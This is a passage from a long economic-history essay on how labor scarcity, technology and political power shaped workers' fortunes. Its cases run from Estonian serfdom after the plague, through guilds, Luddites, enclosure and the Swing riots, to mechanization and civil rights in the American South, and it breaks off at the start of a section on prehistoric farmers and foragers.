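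Acemoglu and Wolitzky think eastern Europe resembled the case with few towns. Its cities were small and weak, and western Europeans were buying more of its grain, which raised the value of forced labor. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with data. In their main model, each lord also acts alone, so the model does not explain why some groups of lords cooperated better than others.

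### Three plagues in Estonia

*Contagious Coercion* (Raster, 2023) tested the link between labor scarcity and coercion in Estonia, which suffered three major plagues between 1601 and 1712. A small Baltic German elite owned most of the land and ruled over Estonian serfs. Written contracts recorded how much land each serf household had and how many days its members had to work for the lord.

Raster measured coercion by the number of days of labor owed each week per *Haken*, a unit of about six hectares of suitable land. In 1732 the average was 27.5 days. Since most households had a quarter to a half of a *Haken*, a family typically owed the lord 7 to 14 days a week, which it had to divide among its workers.

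The plague of 1710–12 killed about 57 percent of Estonia's people. Losses ranged from none on some manors to every serf on others. Within each county, population density, soil, distance to roads and many other conditions did not predict which manors suffered most. Raster could therefore compare manors in the same parish that lost different shares of their people, with less risk that earlier differences between them explained the result.

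Lords demanded more work from manors that had lost more people. Where the population halved, they required about 4.3 more days per *Haken* each week than where it stayed the same, or 16 percent of the average. Population can also change because people move, so Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of disease. This raised the estimate to 9.4 days, but it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about half a day to 18 days.

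The two earlier plagues provide weaker evidence. Halving the population was associated with increases of only 0.07 and 0.4 days. Raster had no death records for those plagues and relied on population counts from about thirty years after each one, when the average manor had more people than before.

Estonian serfs had few ways to use their scarcity against their lords. Baltic Germans controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. Raster also found that scarcity increased coercion more where serfs had fewer outside options and where lords faced less competition for labor.

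### Which gains lasted

As Europe's population slowly recovered, workers lost much of what they had gained in pay. English real wages fell after the middle of the fifteenth century and began to rise permanently only in the seventeenth, when trade was expanding. In northern Italy, real wages fell from the sixteenth century, as the population recovered, until the nineteenth. Spain was already poorer than northern Italy before the plague, and its income per person then stagnated. Economic inequality increased again in the sixteenth century.

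English peasants remained free from serfdom even when labor became cheaper again, but they did not gain secure control of the land. Many former serfs became copyholders, whose tenancies still restricted how they could use their land, and landlords found it easier to combine small farms into large ones. Laborers could leave a bad employer, but they gained no vote in Parliament and so had little say over the law.

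In parts of Germany, the plague may have had political effects that lasted much longer. The political scientists Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler argue that labor coercion was more likely to decline where more people died. They believe that coercion held back local institutions in which people could take part where it survived, and voters in those areas were more conservative in the nineteenth century. The random pattern of plague deaths makes this comparison more credible, although much else changed in German politics over those five hundred years.

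Raster found the opposite in Estonia, where heavier losses led to more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model allows for both results, because the effect of scarcity depends on how good the workers' alternatives are.

### What scarce workers needed

When workers were scarce, lords stood to lose more if a worker left. This gave workers leverage when they had somewhere better to go and lords could not agree to stop them. English serfs could move to a town or to another manor that needed tenants. Estonian lords needed their serfs just as much after 1712, but the same small elite controlled both the manors and entry to the towns.

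To benefit from a shortage, people also needed skills that others could not easily supply. During the Black Death, many Christians blamed Jews for the disease, and about half of the 363 European cities with Jewish communities killed or expelled them. Jedwab and colleagues found that persecution was less likely in cities that had lost more of their people, probably because those cities had a greater need for Jewish merchants, doctors and lenders. The protection was stronger where Jews lent money, but it disappeared where Christian moneylenders worked nearby. It was also weaker near places with a history of accusing Jews of ritual murder.

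The right to leave was not enough by itself either. Estonia's landowners abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819. Former serfs could now move within the country, and those who did went to manors that demanded on average 2.28 fewer days of work per *Haken* each week. But the population had long since recovered, so labor was no longer scarce, and lords still owned nearly all the land. They evicted many peasants and continued to demand labor as rent for another thirty years or more, and living standards fell in the decades after abolition.

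## What happened to craftsmen and guilds when machines took over their work?

Guilds, the associations that controlled most urban crafts in Europe from about 1100, deliberately kept their members' skills scarce, whereas the shortage of workers caused by the Black Death was accidental.

### How a guild turned skill into power

In most European towns, nobody could open a workshop as a weaver or shoemaker without a license from the guild. Applicants usually had to serve as apprentices, work for a master as journeymen, and then qualify as masters. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes how guilds limited the number who succeeded. Most refused Jews, migrants and men without property, and very few admitted women, apart from masters' widows. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the clockmakers' guild allowed no more than 72 masters.

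Guilds were associations of small business owners who had the exclusive right to make and sell certain goods. Often only members could buy the raw materials and hire the workers too, so they could raise prices and hold down costs. Courts enforced these privileges. In 1742 a court jailed a villager's wife for selling foreign nails after the local nailsmith complained. Guild rules could be as hard on employees as on competitors. When a journeyman pinmaker in Normandy left his master against the rules in 1781, his guild fined him as much as he earned in five years.

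Rulers supported guilds because guilds shared the profits with them. In some towns, guild members also governed. From 1293, for example, only guild members could hold the highest offices in Florence.

Historians disagree about whether guilds benefited customers. Defenders argue that guilds guaranteed quality, passed on skills and encouraged invention, and some doubt that guilds could enforce their monopolies. Ogilvie replies that people would hardly have paid high fees to join, or paid to defend or attack guild privileges, if those privileges had no effect. The fees show that membership was valuable, but its value could have come from a monopoly or from a reputation for good work.

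The evidence on training counts more clearly against the guilds' defenders. The University of Cambridge's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, which sets out Ogilvie's findings, reports that 60 percent of Italian guilds had no training requirements and that a third to a half of guild apprentices dropped out. Guilds probably trained some people well, but they could have done so without excluding women and Jews.

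### Many guilds lost their powers before machines arrived

Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. During the Reformation, the crown dissolved religious guilds and confiscated the religious property of craft guilds, and it later granted few new charters outside London. Merchants also moved work to the countryside, where town guilds had no authority. By the time cotton spinning moved into factories, Manchester and Birmingham had either no guilds or powerless ones.

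Governments elsewhere protected guilds for much longer. Most European states blocked imports of cheap ribbons woven on a frame that made several at once. In France, the minister Turgot abolished most guilds in 1776, but the crown restored them within months of his dismissal. The revolutionary government abolished them for good in 1791 and banned workers' associations the same year. French armies then forced the reform on countries they occupied.

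In 1810 and 1811, after its defeat by Napoleon, Prussia opened most trades to anyone who bought a license. Its government needed revenue and hoped for faster growth. In England, a law of 1563 still required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades. Craftsmen petitioned Parliament to enforce it, but Parliament repealed the requirement in 1814.

These decisions removed legal protection from tailors, shoemakers and bakers decades before factories could do their work. Guild masters had depended on rulers to keep competitors out, and they lost that protection when rulers found other sources of revenue or came to see guilds as an obstacle to growth.

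### Spinning machines created a boom in hand weaving

English cotton weavers had little legal protection. Weaving was easy to learn, and families could do it at home. Spinning machines at first made weavers more valuable by producing far more yarn for them to weave. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795.

In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017), Robert Allen estimates that the number of handloom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building laborer's.

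Allen argues that these high earnings encouraged inventors to replace the weavers. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But it could run longer each day, and the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers. Mills could also use a new dressing machine, which prepared the yarn in advance and let one worker and an assistant run two looms.

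When hand weavers earned boom-level wages, a standard piece of cloth sold for about 300 pence. Allen estimates that a power loom with a dressing machine could match that price at 33 passes a minute. At pre-boom wages, the piece would have sold for 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. Power looms did not reach that speed until around 1820.

These figures come from a model, but the history of Irish linen supports them. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, but weavers in Ulster, where pay was low, still worked by hand in the 1840s. Manufacturers there adopted power looms after the Famine reduced the number of workers and wages rose. Low pay had protected the weavers' jobs but gave them no power over their employers.

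### Pay collapsed before most of the jobs disappeared

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, trace what happened to English cotton weavers after the boom:

| Period | Handloom weavers | Weekly earnings (pence) | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | about 240,000 | 75 | about 100,000 |

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in pay mainly to automation, but the timing suggests that the power loom was not the main cause at first. Weavers' pay had already fallen by 59 percent by 1820, when power looms would have produced only about a tenth of the cloth even if each did the work of two hand weavers. War had closed foreign markets, and the boom had drawn thousands into a trade that anyone could enter. A guild might have kept pay higher by shutting out newcomers, but many of them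 were former spinners who had lost their work to machines.

The power loom explains the later decline much better. The share of cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from 5 percent around 1815 to 95 percent around 1845. Many hand weavers stayed in the trade because they disliked factory discipline, but they also had few alternatives. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. John Maxwell, a Scottish member of Parliament, said in 1835 that unions in other trades turned weavers away to protect their own members' pay.

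### Parliament refused to set a minimum wage

Weavers asked Parliament for help for almost thirty years. In May 1808 George Rose proposed a minimum rate of pay for each piece of cotton cloth and said that employers had agreed to it. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that nearly every other speaker opposed it, and Rose withdrew the proposal. Several speakers argued that employers would dismiss workers. Sir Robert Peel, a leading cotton manufacturer, blamed the weavers' distress on the closure of foreign markets and doubted that many employers supported the bill.

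Some weavers also thought a wage law would not help. After the bill failed, the people of Royton, near Manchester, issued a handbill that blamed the war and urged protesting weavers to go back to work. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces it.

In 1811, a Commons committee rejected both a wage law and public money for weavers. According to Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, the committee objected to any interference with "the freedom of trade" and feared that payments to one group would lead others to expect them. Petitions kept coming, including three from Bolton in 1834, one from 10,000 residents, one from magistrates and clergy, and one from 45 manufacturers.

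The following year Maxwell proposed another wage bill. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records his complaint that Parliament protected landowners and distillers from foreign competition while telling weavers to accept the market price. Another member, William Gillon, pointed out that Parliament had voted £20 million to compensate slave owners for abolition and challenged the government to offer the weavers as much. The government did not offer the money or a minimum wage.

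Opponents of a minimum wage for hand weavers had a reasonable economic argument. Allen's figures suggest that higher pay would have made power looms more attractive, so weavers could have lost their jobs sooner. But that was no reason to refuse them compensation, which would not have raised the price of their work.

Most weavers could not vote, which made it easier for Parliament to refuse their demands. Fewer than 10 percent of British men had the vote before 1832, and the reform of that year mainly extended it to people with property. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, notes that members of Parliament discussed a minimum wage much more sympathetically in 1795 than in 1808. A lack of votes does not explain this change, because no more workers could vote in 1795 than in 1808. By 1808 more members believed that governments should leave wages to the market.

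### What the Luddites attacked and asked for

In March 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking their employers' knitting frames. They later signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Randall (2006) explains in *Engines of Mischief* that these first Luddites did not object to machinery in general and worked on complex machines themselves.

The Luddites objected to using wide frames to make cheap stockings called "cut-ups", which were cut from a flat piece of knitted cloth and sewn together. This took less skill than knitting a whole stocking, so employers could give the work to untrained apprentices for lower pay. Employers had long used wide frames for other goods without any trouble. The Luddites demanded the old rates of pay and an end to cut-ups. They also appealed to a charter that Charles II had granted to the Framework Knitters' Company,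 a guild, because they believed the charter allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

The Luddites' threats worked briefly. After a crowd broke fifty frames in one village, the Nottingham merchants who controlled the trade recommended paying the old rates for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have lasted through the summer, then collapsed as business got worse, and the attacks resumed. By February 1812 the Luddites had broken about a thousand machines, according to The Victorian Web.

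The name "Luddite" spread to other trades. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire attacked frames that did their work, and Luddites in Lancashire attacked steam looms. In April 1812, a Stockport manufacturer received a letter threatening to burn his factory unless he removed his dressing machines within seven days. Allen calculates that dressing machines had made the first power looms profitable.

In 1812, Parliament raised the penalty for frame-breaking from transportation to a penal colony to death. The government also sent 12,000 troops, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Meanwhile, the stocking knitters' committee, led by Gravenor Henson, had lobbied peacefully for more than five months for a bill to regulate their trade. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords*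 (2012) reports that the Lords rejected it in one afternoon.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a threat to the state's survival persuades an elite to share power. The Luddites could damage property, but they could not pose that threat. Their attacks took place in a few counties, and the trades involved had different grievances. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 barred workers from forming unions to bargain over pay. Employers could agree not to hire workers who had left another firm, and the government did nothing to stop them.

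Legal unions would probably have helped stocking knitters more than weavers. Knitters did not yet compete with steam-powered machines, so a strike could stop production, while a weavers' strike would have given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms.

### Who gained, and when

Successful factory owners made large profits, and customers got cheaper cloth. Most workers waited much longer for a share of the gains. Cotton factory workers' real wages barely rose between about 1820 and 1850, even though the industry had become far more productive.

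Historians still disagree about how much real wages rose across the British economy between 1770 and 1833. Estimates range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the choice of wage and price data. Acemoglu and Johnson favor price figures that show little improvement in real wages before the late 1820s. They think most people began to benefit only after about 1850, when new industries had created many new kinds of work and a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64.

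American evidence suggests that new technology often hurts older workers. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes research that used patents and census records to measure how technology affected occupations between 1850 and 2020. Employment grew more slowly in occupations where more of the work resembled what new inventions did, and people already in those jobs lost more than new entrants. Unlike younger workers, who could choose another trade, older workers had already spent years learning skills that had become less valuable.

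### How German masters regained their protection

German craftsmen recovered some of the legal privileges their guilds had lost. After protests during the revolution of 1848, Prussia restored examinations for many trades, but the North German Confederation removed most restrictions again in 1869. In 1897 a German law created chambers of crafts, public bodies that craft businesses had to support. It also let a majority of local masters in a trade make guild membership compulsory for the rest.

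The Nazi government went further in 1935 and required anyone running a craft business to hold a master's certificate. American occupation authorities opened the trades in their zone after the war, but West Germany restored the requirement nationwide in 1953.

Votes helped the masters in 1897, but factory workers could also vote and outnumbered them. The masters had an advantage because conservative and Catholic parties wanted small business owners as allies against the Social Democrats, the party of many factory workers. The masters were also well organized. Local guilds had survived as voluntary associations, and the new chambers charged compulsory fees, which helped solve the masters' collective action problem.

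The law of 1935 shows that masters did not always need votes to gain protection from competition. The Nazis had courted craftsmen before taking power, but afterwards they had no free elections to win. They still gave masters more protection, while bringing the guilds under state control.

Many masters also did work that factories had not taken over, such as building, baking and repairs. German handloom weavers did not have this advantage. When weavers in Silesia rose against low pay in 1844, Prussian troops suppressed them, much as British troops had suppressed the Luddites. The later laws protected craftsmen whose work people still needed but did not bring back hand weaving.

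In 2004, when unemployment was high, Germany dropped the master's certificate requirement for 53 of 94 crafts. Craft associations campaigned to restore it, arguing that quality and training had suffered. In 2020 the government brought it back for 12 crafts, including tile-laying. Businesses that had already opened without a certificate could continue, so the restriction applied mainly to newcomers.

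## What happened to farm workers who lost their place on the land?

German craft masters regained their protection partly because conservative parties wanted their support. English farm laborers had no such allies and no vote when they lost access to common land and, later, much of their winter work. They waited another half century for political rights. Black farm workers in the American South had lost the vote long before machines began to pick cotton. Black Southerners regained their political rights during the same decades in which planters stopped needing their labor.

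### How a parish enclosed its land

In 1750 the land in more than a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. A farmer there typically owned strips scattered across several large open fields. Villagers also had common rights over land they did not own. They could graze animals on the fields after the harvest, cut turf for fuel, and dig clay or stone for building.

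Enclosure ended these rights and divided the land into separate private farms. Landowners could enclose a whole parish by agreement only if they all consented, but an act of Parliament let the supporters overrule the rest (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024, *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*).

The supporters first drew up a petition and a draft bill. They had to post the petition on the church door for three summer Sundays and send Parliament a list of all the landowners, showing the value of each owner's land and whether the owner agreed, objected or was neutral. No law fixed the necessary majority until 1836, but Parliament usually expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land, measured by value, to agree.

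Counting by value favored large owners. In a hypothetical parish, one man owns land worth £900 a year and 20 smallholders own land worth £10 a year each. The large owner holds 82 percent of the value, so he can meet either threshold even if all the smallholders object. A laborer who kept a cow on the common but owned no land had no say.

A committee of members of Parliament then checked the bill against a long list of rules, and the House of Commons usually followed its advice. If the bill passed, commissioners (usually three) came to the parish to hear claims. They decided which rights were valid and gave each successful claimant a compact piece of land, called an allotment. At Kingston Deverill this took from June 1782 to August 1785.

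Landowners shared the costs of enclosure, which included lawyers, a survey, new roads and fences. They averaged at least £12 an acre, so the owner of 20 acres owed about £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Owners who could not borrow might have to sell. In an article for the Cato Institute, Heldring and colleagues cite research showing that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure, but did not change in parishes that were not enclosed.

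### More wheat, but fewer owners

Supporters of enclosure expected better harvests, because farmers in open fields had to agree with each other before they could try a new crop or rotation. Simply comparing enclosed and open parishes can't test this, since the parishes with the most to gain were more likely to petition for enclosure.

Heldring and colleagues instead used differences in how Parliament treated petitions. Local members usually sat on the committees that considered them, and some groups of members passed more bills than others. For each parish, they calculated how often petitions from nearby parishes with similar representation had succeeded. A parish in an area where most bills passed was more likely to enclose, for reasons that probably had little to do with its own soil or farmers.

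They estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent in parishes where Parliament's attitude decided whether enclosure happened. They also estimate that it raised the Gini coefficient for land, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.22. The average was already 0.74, so an increase that large would leave nearly all the land in a few hands, which makes the direction of the result easier to believe than its exact size.

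For England as a whole, the estimated gain in yields is 75 to 78 percent smaller, at about 10 or 11 percent. Many parishes had already enclosed some of their land and so had less to gain from an act of Parliament. Robert Allen had earlier found a difference of only about 2 percent between enclosed and open parishes.

Even a 10 percent gain might have paid for some compensation to everyone who used the commons. But commissioners compensated only people whose rights they recognized, and many villagers who used the land by custom had no document to prove their rights.

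### What families lost with the commons

A cow could be worth up to half a male laborer's yearly wage. Tan (2002), in *‘The Bull Is Half the Herd’*, explains why so many small owners, including some who received land, gave up their cows after enclosure. A cow produces milk only after she has had a calf, so her owner needs a bull. One bull could serve about 20 cows, but few poor families could afford to keep a bull for a single cow.

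Open-field villages required certain landowners to provide a bull for the common herd, and village juries fined those who did not. In Raunds, Northamptonshire, a landowner got into trouble for charging for a bull that he was supposed to supply free. After enclosure, a family might have enough grass for a cow but no bull to breed it with. At Barton Mills in Suffolk, landowners who received 20 to 25 acres of good land sold their entire herds of 7 to 10 cows.

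The commons provided more than milk. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, used market prices to estimate the value of common rights and argued that they mattered a great deal to working families. Women and children used these rights the most, so enclosure left whole families more dependent on wages. The historian J. M. Neeson similarly argued in *Commoners* (1993) that common rights had given many villagers in Northamptonshire a partial living that did not depend on an employer.

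Some contemporaries disliked the commons because they made workers less dependent on wages. Humphries quotes Plymley, a writer on Shropshire farming, who complained that the common "operates upon their minds as a sort of independence" and led men to miss days of work. A family that got milk and free fuel from the common could more easily refuse a bad wage, until enclosure took the common away.

But many laborers may never have had that option. In *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), Leigh Shaw-Taylor found that most laborers in ten settlements in the south and east Midlands had no common rights before enclosure. This is strong evidence, at least for that region, against the older view that enclosure turned a mass of independent villagers into wage laborers.

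This objection is weaker against Humphries and Tan, because a woman could collect fuel or leftover grain without having the right to graze a cow, and Tan counts people who kept animals on the common illegally among the losers. Enclosure probably did the most harm to the minority of laborers who owned cows. Other laborers already lived mainly on wages, but they lost some of what had helped them through the winter.

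### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, was the main winter work on many English farms and provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. Men did it by hand with a flail, a stick that swings from a wooden handle. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could operate it. Farmers began buying many more of these machines after 1810, when they became cheaper and more reliable.

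In August 1830, laborers in Kent began a wave of unrest that spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents. Protesters burned haystacks, demanded money and food, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of the year. Many landowners and farmers received threatening letters from "Captain Swing", an imaginary figure like Ned Ludd.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and official farm surveys to locate threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent in the others. Rioters could only break machines where farmers had them, but most of the unrest took other forms.

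Farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying machines, which would make the link between machines and riots look weaker than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew more wheat on lighter soils. Parishes with light soil had no more unrest than others before 1830, but then had both more machines and more riots.

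Using soil in this way, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to more than six riots, compared with less than half a riot in their simpler calculations. The larger number is hard to take literally, but their records did miss most of the machines. Advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked one.

The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing centers. Laborers there were more likely to find other work, so they could leave rather than protest ("exit" rather than "voice", in Hirschman's terms). The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Both results come from simple comparisons, but they suggest that people were more likely to riot over a lost job when they had no other way to support themselves.

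The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19. The riots may still have slowed mechanization. In a working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but their published article does not repeat this finding.

### A Reform Act that left the laborers out

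While the riots were spreading, the Whig party formed a government that wanted to give seats in Parliament to growing cities and the vote to more property owners. The Tories opposed the plan. In March 1831 the Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301, and the government called an election to win a larger majority.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether the riots affected the 1831 election. They counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results with earlier ones. On average, the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Each riot near a constituency added about half a percentage point to their share there.

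By this estimate, the riots raised the reformers' share by 5.2 points, to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the total increase, although 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects large enough to explain the whole increase. Local riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no clear difference, so voters seem to have responded to violence they could see for themselves.

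This is better evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory than the timing of reform alone, but it differs in an important way from their model, in which the elite gives the vote to the people who threaten it. The Reform Act of 1832 instead gave the vote to townspeople and tenant farmers with enough property, raising the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. Agricultural laborers still had no vote.

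The Swing rioters had no union, and most made no clear political demands. They frightened voters enough to make reform more likely, but they had nobody to bargain for them over its contents. Two years after the reform, the new Parliament passed a Poor Law intended to deny relief to able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse. Many male farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884, twelve years after forming a national union.

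### Sharecropping in the American South

After the United States abolished slavery in 1865, most formerly enslaved people in the South still worked on white-owned land. Many became sharecroppers. A landowner provided a cabin, some land, a mule and tools, and usually took about half of the cotton crop. The family bought food on credit until the harvest and often ended the year in debt.

Black men gained the vote soon after the Civil War, but between 1890 and about 1908 Southern states took it away from most of them through poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that local officials could apply unfairly. In Louisiana, registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Planters depended on Black labor throughout these years, which gave them a reason to want workers who could not vote for better schools or fairer courts.

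In *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters offered their workers protection in return for loyalty, a system they call paternalism. A planter might pay a doctor's bill or persuade the sheriff to release someone from jail. The system worked because the law gave Black workers so little protection, and a worker who left the plantation would lose the planter's protection.

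Government pensions or unemployment pay would have made workers less dependent on their planter. Southern members of Congress, who rarely faced serious opponents and so stayed in office long enough to lead important committees, could block or weaken such programs. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers and domestic servants, who made up a large share of the Black workforce. The planters' interests may not fully explain the exclusion, because officials also worried that contributions would be hard to collect from farms and private homes.

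### Did machines drive workers away?

Planters began to need fewer tenants before they had a machine that could pick cotton. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many used the money to replace sharecroppers with tractors and hired hands. But planters still needed many people at harvest.

In October 1944 the Hopson plantation, near Clarksdale, Mississippi, demonstrated mechanical cotton pickers to a large crowd. Nicholas Lemann reports in *The Promised Land* (1991) that picking a bale by machine cost the plantation $5.26, compared with $39.41 by hand, and that each machine did the work of about 50 people. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950, roughly half in 1960 and nearly all by 1970.

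Alston and Ferrie argue that planters then lost their reason to defend paternalism, because they no longer needed to keep a loyal workforce through the year. Southern politicians therefore had less reason to fight federal welfare programs, which Congress greatly expanded in the 1960s. The timing fits their argument, although the large Democratic majority after the 1964 election also made such programs easier to pass.

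Their argument explains changes in welfare much better than changes in civil rights. Only one of the 22 senators from the former Confederate states voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Planters who no longer cared whether workers received welfare could still want to keep them from voting.

Workers also left before the machines arrived. More than a million Black Southerners moved north between 1910 and 1940, many of them to factory jobs that opened during the First World War. *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), by Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu, examines how such departures affected farming. In 1927 the Mississippi River flooded a large area of the South, and planters tried to stop Black workers from leaving the relief camps. But flooded counties lost more of their Black population than similar counties nearby, and the loss lasted. Landowners in the flooded counties then mechanized more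 than those in the nearby ones.

Since the flood had nothing to do with new machinery, this is good evidence that a loss of workers can cause mechanization. The flood also killed animals and ruined equipment, which may have made some owners more willing to change how they farmed. Still, the planters' efforts to keep their workers suggest that they did not yet have machines they preferred to those workers. Unlike Estonian lords after the plague, the planters could not stop workers from reaching the cities.

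### Leaving the South and gaining a vote

More than 4 million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. A sharecropper who moved to Chicago could register and vote, whereas an English laborer who moved to Manchester in 1830 found factory work but had no vote, because the city had no member of Parliament.

Álvaro Calderón, Vasiliki Fouka and Marco Tabellini measured the political effects of migration from the South in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences* (2023). Migrants might have chosen places where white residents were already more sympathetic, so they predicted where migrants would go based on where earlier migrants from the same parts of the South had settled. Places with more arrivals had more support for the Democratic Party and more civil rights activism, and their members of Congress became more likely to promote civil rights laws.

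Migration increased support for civil rights in the North. Part of that increase came from white voters, including some who worked alongside the migrants or belonged to the same unions. But discrimination continued, and other white voters moved to the suburbs or fought to keep Black families out of their neighborhoods.

Many of the South's most determined opponents of segregation moved north. Hirschman thought this kind of departure could weaken protest in the place people left. But the migrants gained votes in the North that they could use to help those who stayed, because Congress could override Southern state governments.

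### What the civil rights movement did

People in the South still had to force change, often at great risk. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped riding the city's segregated buses. They organized car pools, paid for them with donations, and kept the boycott going for 381 days until a court ruling ended segregation on the buses. Their leverage came from being most of the bus company's passengers, not from farm work.

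Economic change had made this kind of organizing easier. The sociologist Doug McAdam argued in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982) that the decline of cotton farming brought more Black Southerners into towns, where churches, colleges and local branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People grew stronger. These organizations helped people act together because a minister, for example, could announce a boycott to hundreds of people at once and collect money for those who lost their jobs.

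In the countryside, planters could still punish people who tried to vote. Fannie Lou Hamer had worked on a Mississippi plantation for 18 years when she tried to register in 1962, and the owner told her to withdraw her application or leave. She left and became one of the civil rights movement's best-known leaders. That winter, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing federal food to thousands of poor people during a voter registration campaign. Activists brought in food from other states, and more residents joined the campaign.

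These reprisals show that workers became easier to punish as planters needed them less. A planter who needed every picker in 1920 had a reason not to evict a family, and mechanical pickers removed that reason. The movement still succeeded, partly because it showed the rest of the country the violence of Southern officials. After police attacked marchers in Selma, Alabama, in March 1965, President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a voting rights bill, which became law in August. The law let federal officials register voters in places with a record of discrimination. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7 percent before the act to about 60 percent in 1967.

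The spread of mechanical pickers can't explain that jump, which took only two years. Machines and migration had weakened the planters' hold over Black workers, and the movement used that opening to win a law backed by federal enforcement.

### Willhelm's warning

The sociologist Sidney Willhelm doubted that legal rights would be enough. In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), he argued that white Americans had exploited Black people for their labor and so had needed them. He expected automation to remove that need while racism remained. Employers could then treat Black applicants equally under the law and still hire almost none of them, because the available jobs required skills that schools had denied them.

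Willhelm feared that Black Americans would share the fate of Native Americans, whose land white settlers had wanted more than their labor. He thought confinement or even extermination was possible.

The worst of what Willhelm predicted did not happen. Black voters kept their rights, and the number of Black elected officials grew from about 1,500 in 1970 to about 9,000 in 2000. The official poverty rate for Black Americans fell from 55 percent in 1959 to 34 percent in 1970 and 19 percent in 2019. With help from antidiscrimination law, many Black workers found jobs in government offices, hospitals and other places that had once excluded them. Willhelm had underestimated the range of new jobs and the value of the new rights.

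He was closer to the truth about men with little education. Patrick Bayer and Kerwin Kofi Charles's *Divergent Paths* (2018) compared the earnings of Black and white men, including those without jobs, whom most wage statistics leave out. The gap in median earnings narrowed from 1940 until the 1970s, then widened, and by 2014 it was about as large as in 1950. More men had stopped working, and more were in prison.

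Becky Pettit and Bruce Western estimated in *Mass Imprisonment and the Life Course* (2004) that about 60 percent of Black men born in the late 1960s who did not finish high school had been to prison by their early thirties. Automation was only one cause of their difficulties. Factories also left the cities where their parents had settled, and lawmakers lengthened prison sentences. Many states then barred people with felony convictions from voting, sometimes for life, so some of the men with the weakest position in the labor market also lost the vote.

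## What happened to foragers, herders and colonized peoples when states wanted their land?

When newcomers want people's land more than their labor, as in Willhelm's comparison with Native Americans, those people can't gain much by refusing to work. They may still have influence if the newcomers need them for something else, such as trade or help in a war, or if driving them away would be too difficult.

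### Farmers and foragers in prehistoric Europe

Farming reached Europe with migrants from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. People with Anatolian ancestry were living in the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and in Denmark about 5,900 years ago. Good soil could feed many more farmers than foragers (people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering), and farmers did not need the foragers' labor to cultivate it.

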